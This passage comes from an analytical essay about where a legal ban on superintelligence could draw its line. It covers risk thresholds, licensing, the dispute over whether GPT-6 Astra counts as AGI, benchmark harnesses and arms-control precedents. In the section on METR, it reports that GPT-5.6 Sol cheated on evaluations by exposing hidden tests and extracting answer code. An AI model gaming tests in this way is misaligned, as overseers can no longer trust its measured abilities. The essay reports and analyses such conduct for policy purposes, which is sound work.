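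| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

A limit of this kind has advantages over a list. It can put cyberattacks and pandemics on the same scale, so a government doesn't accidentally tolerate a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. A company that has committed to a number will also find it harder to decide later that whatever its system does is acceptable. The limit need not change when engineers invent a new kind of AI, because it doesn't depend on how the system works.

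However, the table also shows that tolerable risk is partly a matter of taste. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British authorities accept a risk 100,000 times larger than the Swiss authorities do. The two activities differ, which may explain some of the gap. But probability, like computation, has no natural threshold, and if two friendly European democracies can choose such different limits, there is little reason to expect the United States and China to choose the same one independently.

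Estimating the risk is harder still. A regulator might divide a biological attack into five steps (having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it) and ask how likely an attacker with AI is to succeed at each. If the legal limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds, an expert who gives every step a 20 per cent chance would permit the system, because multiplying the five chances gives about 1 in 3,100. An expert who gives every step 40 per cent would get about 1 in 98 and forbid it. A twofold disagreement about each step thus becomes a 32-fold disagreement about the overall risk.

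Both experts have also assumed that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume this independence and that it is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. In the extreme case, anyone who manages one step manages them all. The first expert's estimate then rises from 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 5, which reverses the verdict even though the estimates for the individual steps haven't changed.

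Experts at the workshop also warned that a risk model covers only the scenarios somebody thought of, so its total is often a lower bound, whereas a regulator setting a safety limit needs to know how bad things could be. The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. No AI catastrophe has happened to allow that comparison, and the limit is meant to prevent one. Trials that measure how much an AI model helps novices can check individual steps in the risk model, but they can't check its total.

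Sincere estimates of the danger can differ widely, as the debate showed. Asked for the probability of doom, Ball put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if governments do nothing. They were not estimating exactly the same event, and Ball later said he had made up his figure on the spot, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a second release of the recording. But a limit of 1 per cent would allow everything if the regulator agreed with Ball and almost nothing if it agreed with Tegmark. A company could also look for assessors whose estimates are low.

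Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They want developers to choose a tolerable level of risk, work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and then base decisions mainly on tests of those abilities. This lets people debate the uncertain risk estimates while they are writing the rules, and inspectors can then test for abilities, which is easier than estimating risk.

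### Safety standards without a definition

Tegmark thinks a law can avoid defining superintelligence. He compared AI with medicine, where the regulator asks the manufacturer to test for side effects of every kind and independent experts weigh the results. A ban only on drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop a drug that damages the kidneys. For AI, he would have the government name the harms that society will not accept, such as arming terrorists or overthrowing the state, and make the company show that its system won't cause them. He would be happy to start with one light requirement, that the company make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government.

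If nobody can estimate the risk of a very capable system, a prosecutor can't prove that it is dangerous, and its developer can't show that it is safe. Because this proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, the system would stay off the market. The most worrying systems would therefore be banned until the science improves, which is roughly what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

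Licensing also makes part of the line easy to see, because an outsider can quickly check whether a system has a licence, even if experts may argue for months over whether it is safe. This could help a lot within one country. It helps much less between rival countries, because each government would run its own agency and could license its own national champion on generous terms.

Ball replied that companies can't prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone could write an equivalent list for something as general as AI. Tegmark answered that a government can set an acceptable failure rate and leave the method to the company, as with nuclear reactors. That works if the company can calculate the rate. Reactor designers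 know a great deal about how pumps and valves fail, but nobody knows as much about how an AI might escape control.

Ball's other worry was that the agency wouldn't confine itself to catastrophe. He said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but wouldn't be very concerned about the results. He was more concerned about a panel of unions and other interested parties, because it might block a beneficial model to protect jobs. The fear is reasonable, and it gives supporters of a danger-based line a good reason to keep the list of harms short.

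A licensing system still needs some definition, because the law must specify who has to apply for a licence. According to Ball, a company was able to release genetically engineered mouth bacteria without consulting the US medicines regulator because they count as probiotics under the statute. Tegmark would cover any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which mostly shifts the dispute to which experts are plausible. The host of Cognitive Revolution signed the Statement on Superintelligence but conceded that turning it into effective policy would not be easy.

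### Can a ban on outcomes act in time?

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* supports a law that follows the danger but objects to definitions such as "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". It argues that a rule based only on the final outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Courts can manage with fuzzy definitions of ordinary crimes because a mistake, such as confusing murder with manslaughter, is tragic for the people involved but society survives it.

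The lawyer also predicts that companies would go as close to the limit of a vague ban as they could, and compares them with multinationals that legally avoid tax and get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what the law was meant to prevent. The lawyer would instead forbid specific precursors of a catastrophe, and cites nuclear inspectors' figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium as a model of precision. For AI, the candidates include the ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale, and deceive people systematically. The lawyer offers these only as illustrations, and none has a numerical threshold yet.

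The objection about timing is too strong. The UK bill covers a system that "can" cause serious damage, so a court could in principle apply it before any damage occurred. The post mentions that European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and "adequate" has no numerical threshold either. Precision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to apply before harm occurs.

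Proof is the more serious difficulty. A prosecutor would have to show that a system could paralyse the police even though it had never done so, and the defence would call experts to say that it couldn't. Reasonable doubt is enough to acquit, and on a question like this there will nearly always be some. An outcome definition is therefore much more useful in a licensing law, where the burden of proof is on the developer, than in a criminal statute.

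The prediction about avoidance depends partly on the penalties. The lawyer expected an AI ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines that a rich company can treat as a business expense. Both 2026 bills include prison terms. An executive who faces 20 years in prison will probably stay further from the line, but judges may also be more reluctant to convict when the line is so hard to locate.

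Commenters on the post disagreed about whether vagueness is a fault. One who works in Tokyo wrote that Japan's tax authority deliberately uses ambiguous lines, punishes companies that obey the letter of the law but not its spirit, and publishes answers to companies' questions. In this account, companies behave better because they don't know exactly where the line is. The lawyer doubted that this would work in Europe and worried that firms would move their riskiest projects abroad. The Japanese approach also depends on a professional authority whose judgement companies respect, and no such authority exists over the United States and China.

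Another commenter proposed starting with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves. Someone else would have banned everything except systems that are verifiably incapable of being dangerous. The reply was that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon, as anything not proven free of nuclear material, would cover a glass of tap water. A definition that broad would quickly lose public support. But physicists can rule out tap water because they know roughly how much nuclear material a bomb needs, and nobody knows the equivalent quantity for AI.

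One reader doubted that many people had proposed outcome bans, since most of the plans they had seen would limit computing power. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad and had really been about campaigners' language. Tegmark defended such language in the debate, saying that the Statement on Superintelligence was deliberately vague so that people could agree on the aim before experts settled the details. That is a fair defence of a slogan, but ControlAI has since put an outcome definition in a draft bill, and the lawyer's criticism applies in full to that.

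### When a cruder rule is better

Legal scholars call a precise requirement, such as "no faster than 50", a rule, and an open-ended one, such as "no dangerous speeds", a standard. Tegmark's "safety standards" could be either. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write, because someone must decide its content in advance, while a standard takes more work each time anybody applies it. Rules are therefore worth the trouble when the same situation comes up often. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer treated a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. A driver who ignores the speed limit whenever the road looks safe is therefore applying a standard.

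A small calculation shows what is at stake for AI. Suppose that developers propose 100 systems, of which 10 are dangerous. A precise rule stops 8 of the 10 but also forbids 20 harmless systems. A standard would make no mistakes if people applied it perfectly, but hopeful developers and uncertain officials let 4 dangerous systems through and forbid 5 harmless ones. If each dangerous system does damage D and each forbidden harmless system costs society L, the totals are:

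- precise rule: 2D + 20L
- vague standard: 4D + 5L

The rule is better when D is more than 7.5 times L, and in a catastrophe D would surely be higher than that. But if the rule missed 5 dangerous systems, it would be worse on both counts, however great the damage. High stakes therefore favour whichever line lets fewer dangerous systems through once people have made their usual mistakes in applying it, which may not be the simple rule.

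Kaplow's point about frequency favours a standard here. A speed limit has to govern millions of drivers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so a government could examine each system separately. But courts usually clarify a standard case by case, and with AI the first bad case might be the catastrophe itself. Distrust between governments is another reason to prefer a rule. A government is better off with a cruder test it can check for itself than with its rival's opinion on whether the rival's own system is dangerous.

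A list of dangerous abilities with numerical thresholds could track the danger to some extent and still be fairly easy to check, since its drafters would consider the danger and inspectors would only have to run the tests. Human-level performance tracks the danger less closely than such a list and is less exact than a count of computing operations. Its only possible compensation is being easier to recognise in practice, so much of the case for it depends on whether inspectors from rival countries would agree that a particular system had reached human level.

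## Whether anyone could tell that human level had been reached

People can understand a line and still disagree about who has crossed it. Everyone knows what "tall" means, but two people looking at a crowd will pick out different tall men unless one of them has a tape measure. Auditors can check the limit of 10^25 computing operations, but few voters could explain it. The public has to understand a prohibition line to support it, and inspectors from rival countries have to reach the same verdict on whether a particular system has crossed it. Human level is easy to understand, but it is less certain that inspectors could agree on whether a system had reached it. An argument in September 2026 gave some evidence on this question.

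### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios noted that Sanders announced his proposed ban on the same day. The ban would cover superintelligence, which is a more advanced milestone than AGI.

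Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, which had been trained on Nvidia chips (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, praised the model's progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

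Academics were sceptical too. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not think Astra was AGI either, because AGI had no definition stable enough to judge it by.

The two sides largely agreed about what Astra could do. In a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called it "pretty impressive" and mentioned reports that it was a genuine advance. ARC Prize itself had published Astra's high scores. More testing would probably not have ended the argument, because people were applying different definitions to much the same evidence. Even one person's definition could change. Forrester, a research firm that accepts that AGI has arrived, points out that Marcus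 had helped write a definition in 2025. In this dispute he turned to ten requirements he had set out in a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them describe something closer to superintelligence.

A ban at human level would also change the participants' interests. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. If its executives faced prison for building AGI, they would presumably insist that Astra fell well short, and could cite Walsh's eight-year-old, while supporters of the ban would quote Brockman. An inspector should therefore give little weight to a developer's own announcement that it has or hasn't built AGI.

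### How one model scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3, the test that Brockman celebrated, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who finished the same level.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which shows it each stage of the game and controls what information it retains. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra kept the notes it had chosen to carry forward but lost the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that they still fit.

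ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did. These are the scores at five of the six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model's scores on one test ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better in the Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

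Both harnesses have a legitimate use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games once the harness preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger gap in percentage points.

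For a ban, the higher score is more relevant, because a low score may only mean that the examiners used the wrong harness, and they can't know whether someone else will find a better one. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If the legal limit had been 60 per cent, the change of harness would have made Opus 5 unlawful without any retraining. The law would have to specify whether Anthropic, Nvidia or neither had committed the offence.

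### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

How testers treat cheating can matter even more than the harness. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, records how consistently it finishes each one, and estimates its time horizon from the results.

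METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs Sol slipped code into its trial submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's result depended on what it did with these runs:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
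- If METR discards the runs, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The answers can differ this much because some of the affected tasks were long, and long tasks largely determine where the 50 per cent point lies. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on six and fails one. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 75 per cent if the examiners discard those runs and 90 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is then below 16 hours under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above 16 hours under either of the other two.

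A treaty that forbade time horizons above 40 hours would have allowed Sol under METR's usual rule and forbidden it under the other two. It isn't obvious which rule a ban should use. A customer who wants honest work is right to count cheating as failure, but an inspector worried about dangerous abilities might be more alarmed by a model that hacks its test than by one that fails it.

METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models in software and research. That seems a reasonable judgement, but a rival government would have to trust the people who made it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but inspectors in Beijing might not accept this.

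### Uneven ability and the choice of humans

Human level would be hard to identify even with perfect test results, because AI systems are good at different things from people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives OpenAI's figure of 98 per cent for Astra on a test of expert-level mathematics. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, and found that Astra had slipped down the rankings on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Inspectors might therefore disagree about whether Astra had passed human level, depending on whether they started with mathematics or customer service.

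They would also need to agree on which people to compare the AI with. ARC Prize tests ordinary members of the public, while METR bases its task lengths on skilled workers. In his post announcing the ban, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which suggests a comparison with the best person alive. Suppose an AI drafts contracts better than 95 per cent of adults and 40 per cent of lawyers. It is well above human level if "human" means an average adult, slightly below if it means an average lawyer, and far below if it means the best lawyer in the world.

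The human baseline also depends on how the group's performance is measured. ARC Prize tested about 500 people, not selected for skill at puzzles. Its "human baseline" for each level of a game is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If 100 people try a level and 40 finish, the median finisher has done better than about 80 of the 100. The baseline is therefore harder to match than the average person's performance, even though it comes from ordinary people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. If so, Astra's 62.7 per cent, which looked disappointing, may be better than a typical person's score, although OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure and the games may not have been the same.

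The baseline was also too easy to beat. Participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, roughly ten minutes each, and had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could keep notes even under the Standard harness. People with a notebook and more time might well have needed fewer actions. A developer that wanted to delay a ban could therefore ask for better-equipped human testers, while campaigners who wanted it sooner could defend the existing baseline.

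### A score for general intelligence

One response is to decide in advance whom to compare the system with, which abilities to test and how to score them. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, tried to do this. It counts a system as AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient at mental work as a well-educated adult. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Marcus, Bengio, Tegmark and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. People with such different views of AI can evidently agree on a definition, at least when it isn't being used to judge a particular company's product.

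The method is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and underlies nearly all major IQ tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57 per cent. The models did well where knowledge mattered most but had severe weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing new information in long-term memory.

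The project's website still showed only those two models in August 2026. So when people began to argue about Astra the following month, it had no published score under the most detailed definition available. Somebody could still produce one by running the tests.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, commends the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues for building on a century of test construction and for naming its comparison group. But it points out that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that the underlying theory includes. The omission makes sense for software without a body, but a sceptic could use it to argue that even a perfect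 score would not amount to human level.

The way of adding up the abilities has a much larger effect. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities conceal weak ones. In people, an extreme weakness in one area usually makes it hard to function in others. The paper therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For n abilities with scores x₁ to xₙ, the average is

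((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest scores count for more. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 10 per cent on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 91 per cent, but when p is −1 it scores 53 per cent. The paper combines the results over a range of exponents, and on this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent instead of 57. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they reflect different opinions about how much one serious weakness should matter.

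### Whether there is one thing to measure

Perhaps no scoring method can work, because intelligence is not a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test usually do fairly well on others. A single number, called the general factor or *g*, can summarise much of this pattern, though psychologists dispute what it means. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have been having a similar argument, mostly without reading the psychologists' earlier debate.

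The correlation between people's abilities makes it reasonable to call one person generally more able than another, but machines need not show the same pattern. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to promote the idea of AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

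Two hypothetical systems are scored on ten abilities, with the human standard set at 100 for each. System A scores 150 on five and 70 on the other five, while system B scores 99 on all ten. If human level means an average of at least 100, only A has reached it, with an average of 110. If it means at least 95 on every ability, only B has. Both are fair readings of the phrase, and no experiment could show which is correct, because the disagreement is about what to measure. Each government could also choose the reading that allowed its own company's system and prohibited its rival's.

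This objection is sound only for systems with mixed abilities. An AI that is better than the human standard at all ten abilities is above human level however they are weighted, and one that is worse at all ten is below it. A panel of experts could recognise such cases without a precise scale, much as courts decide whether a driver was careless.

Suppose the United States and China each appoint a panel of seven experts, which decides by majority. In a clear case, each expert has a 90 per cent chance of saying that a system has crossed the line, independently of the others. Each panel then says so 99.7 per cent of the time, and the two panels agree more than 99 per cent of the time. In a borderline case, each expert has only a 55 per cent chance of saying yes, and the panels agree about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Real panels could disagree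 even more, because experts from the same country would probably share a definition of human level and perhaps a national loyalty.

A developer that improves its systems step by step will normally reach borderline cases before clear ones. GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points more than GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and came out 29 months later, a rise of about one point a month. If experts disagreed about whether scores between 80 and 100 per cent counted as human level, and progress continued at that pace, the disagreement would last more than a year and a half. A ban that applied only to clear cases would in practice permit systems until they surpassed people at almost everything. Experts would agree by then, but on a line considerably higher than the one most people have in mind.

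### What became of the OpenAI–Microsoft panel

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on the arrival of AGI, and they planned to use a panel to decide whether it had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the arrangement changed. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but lawyers could dispute the meaning of "most" and "valuable". A later agreement reportedly used the test of $100 billion in profits that Aguirre mentions. An accountant could apply that test, but profits depend on OpenAI's sales as much as on its technology.

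In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The two companies evidently did not want to rely on the panel alone, because they agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the idea of a panel after six months. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and iClarified (2026) also reports its removal. There was therefore no panel to consult when Astra appeared in September. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Brockman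 made clear that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake ended up choosing dates over a verdict on AGI. This is some evidence that such verdicts are hard to rely on, though OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity and certainty, and the companies may have had other commercial motives. The panel also had an easier task than treaty inspectors would, because it would have acted only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and OpenAI might have gained by declaring it. No developer would volunteer such a declaration under a ban, so a panel would need the power to open investigations itself and examine unreleased systems.

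### What the public takes the words to mean

The case for human level also assumes that ordinary people share an idea of it. Survey evidence on this is thin. Aguirre writes in the summary of Keep the Future Human that overwhelming majorities, when asked, want slower AI development and do not want smarter-than-human AI that would replace them in their jobs. These answers show what people want, but not what they would count as smarter than human. One respondent may be thinking of a slightly better chatbot and another of a machine that runs the economy, yet both would give the same answer. A more useful survey would describe what several systems can do and ask people in different countries which have reached human level. No such survey appears to have been published.

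News reports provide some indirect evidence, since most people learn terms like AGI from them. In its coverage of Astra, Information Age explained AGI as AI that is as intelligent as humans, while Live Science described AI that can learn and reason like humans. A system that knew a great deal and could not learn anything new might meet the first description but not the second. Musser reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. According to Information Age, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

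Public announcements did not make the arrival of AGI common knowledge. Brockman and Huang made their claims publicly, yet the headline of Roytburg's article presented it as an explanation of why the market didn't care. Investors may have cared more about profits than definitions. But if governments reacted the same way to a breach of a treaty, each could treat whether the breach had happened as a matter of opinion.

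"Superintelligence" had a clearer meaning than "AGI" until President Trump, apparently unaware that the term already had a specific meaning, ordered officials to use it for AI in general. He announced the change in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. According to Common Dreams, he said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and hoped that the rest of the world would follow.

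Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence the next day. Americans who had learned the word from Trump could reasonably think that the two wanted to outlaw every chatbot, while those who had learned it from Sanders could think that Trump wanted to encourage machines beyond human control. The bill's definition would still bind a court, and officials in Beijing can read it. But few voters read statutes, and they can no longer tell from the word alone what the law would forbid.

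## How lines chosen for clarity have fared in arms control and other fields

Governments drew lines around other dangerous things long before AI, and their rivals have had decades to look for ways around those lines. Some crude lines have lasted for generations, while others lasted only until someone had a good reason to cross them.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman argued that a government in a crisis often looks for a gap in its rival's red line and takes what it can by fait accompli, a sudden move that leaves the other side to fight or accept the result. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. This suggests that a government choosing a line should look for the gaps before its rivals do. It doesn't prove that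 vagueness caused the land grabs, because countries also tend to quarrel over places where the border is unclear.

In Altman's account, a red line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from the points on either side, so a small step over it looks trivial. An imprecise line leaves people unsure which acts count as crossing it. An incomplete line lets a rival reach the same goal by a route it doesn't cover. With an unverifiable line, nobody can reliably find out whether the rival has crossed it. None of these weaknesses concerns how much harm the forbidden act would do, so a line can avoid all four and still be in the wrong place.

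A clear line can also fail because someone decides to cross it. Altman and Powers (2022) pointed out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line and leave the other government to deal with the consequences. They wrote in early February 2022, as Russian troops massed on the border of Ukraine. Everyone knew where that border was, and Russia invaded across it three weeks later.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons

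The line against using nuclear weapons developed over decades, without being chosen at any conference. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald credits much of its growth to protest movements and to governments that campaigned at the United Nations. She thinks they made American leaders see using nuclear weapons as shameful as well as risky. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul prefers to call the restraint a tradition, because he thinks leaders were mainly protecting their countries' reputations and avoiding a bad precedent. On either account, the line came from decades of behaviour that a new AI law would not have behind it.

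The line between nuclear and conventional weapons matches the danger only loosely. A small nuclear weapon can be weaker than a large conventional bomb, and the line would not forbid another raid like the one in March 1945, when American aircraft burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But the line against using them in war doesn't cover testing, threats or stockpiling. Governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices in tests, threatened each other repeatedly, and by the mid-1980s owned more than 60,000 warheads. A line can therefore remain unbroken for decades while the damage that crossing it could cause grows. An AI law that forbade companies to run a system above human level, but not to train one, would have the same gap.

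The line against chemical weapons began in 1899, when governments at The Hague agreed by treaty not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army yet had a useful gas weapon. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that this early and partly accidental ban helped set gas apart from other weapons, which suggests that a line can be easier to draw before anyone has much to lose from it. The ban didn't prevent gas warfare. At Ypres in April 1915, the German army released chlorine from cylinders, so its defenders could say that it had fired no projectiles and had kept to the treaty's wording.

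Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1 per cent of the military dead, so a line meant to save as many lives as possible would have prohibited artillery instead. Governments prohibited the use of gas again in 1925, but Italy broke the rule in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen and Iraq in its war with Iran. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killing thousands. Most of the victims could not retaliate with gas, which supports the view that fear of retaliation did much to prevent its use in Europe after 1925.

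The line against chemical weapons survived these breaches. In 1993, governments signed a convention that banned making and keeping the weapons as well as using them, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. This history gives some reason to doubt Schelling's fear that once a limit gives way, there may be no further stopping point. Altman's data on territory give another, since they contain only a few cases of a country taking land from the same neighbour piece by piece.

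Disputes about chemical weapons have often concerned substances near the edge of the ban. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the 1925 protocol didn't cover it. Syria handed over its declared stockpile in 2013 and 2014, but international investigators later blamed its air force for attacks with chlorine, which is also an ordinary industrial chemical. President Barack Obama's red line for Syria was vaguer than the treaty ban. In 2012 he warned against moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, without specifying an amount. Syria's allies could dispute what had happened in each small attack. A large attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013 and led to a disarmament deal instead of the air strikes Obama had threatened.

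### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer precedent for a limit on AI ability, because it drew a line on a continuous scale. In the treaty, signed in July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had wanted a bigger agreement on missiles, and needed a result from their summit.

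The negotiators left the treaty's limit on the size of tests to the two leaders. One negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he expected a figure such as 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. He thought other countries would object to a limit that allowed a test of one megaton (1,000 kilotons). He wrote in his diary that an American official explained the choice of 150 kilotons to guests at a US embassy reception nearly ten years later. Evidently the number had no obvious meaning even to someone who had helped write the treaty.

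The 150-kiloton limit had some military value because it stopped both countries from testing larger warheads at full power. But a 149-kiloton weapon is no safer than a 151-kiloton one, and both could destroy the centre of a city. The limit took effect only at the end of March 1976, which gave weapons designers almost 21 months to finish their bigger tests. The largest Soviet test of 1975 reached 1.3 megatons, and the United States also carried out several large tests. An AI ban that came into force long after its announcement could encourage a similar rush.

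Whether the limit held was in dispute for most of its first 16 years. Foreign scientists could not put a gauge beside a Soviet bomb, so they estimated its yield from the shaking it caused. The usual formula is

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is about 0.75, and a depends on the rocks at the test site and beneath it. The rocks under Nevada absorb more of the waves than those under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a bomb of the same size registers a higher magnitude when it explodes in Kazakhstan. If the Soviet value of a is 0.23 higher and an analyst uses the American value, the estimate will be too large by a factor of 10^(0.23/0.75), or about 2. A legal test of 150 kilotons will then look like an illegal one of about 300.

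The actual dispute was about an error of this size. In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting for the difference in geology, which brought tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons within the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the correction as a way to avoid a confrontation and argued that the Soviet Union was probably cheating. Evernden and Marsh replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that analysts who ignored geology had overestimated Soviet yields and made false accusations. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further, claiming that the accusers had known from the start that the charge was false.

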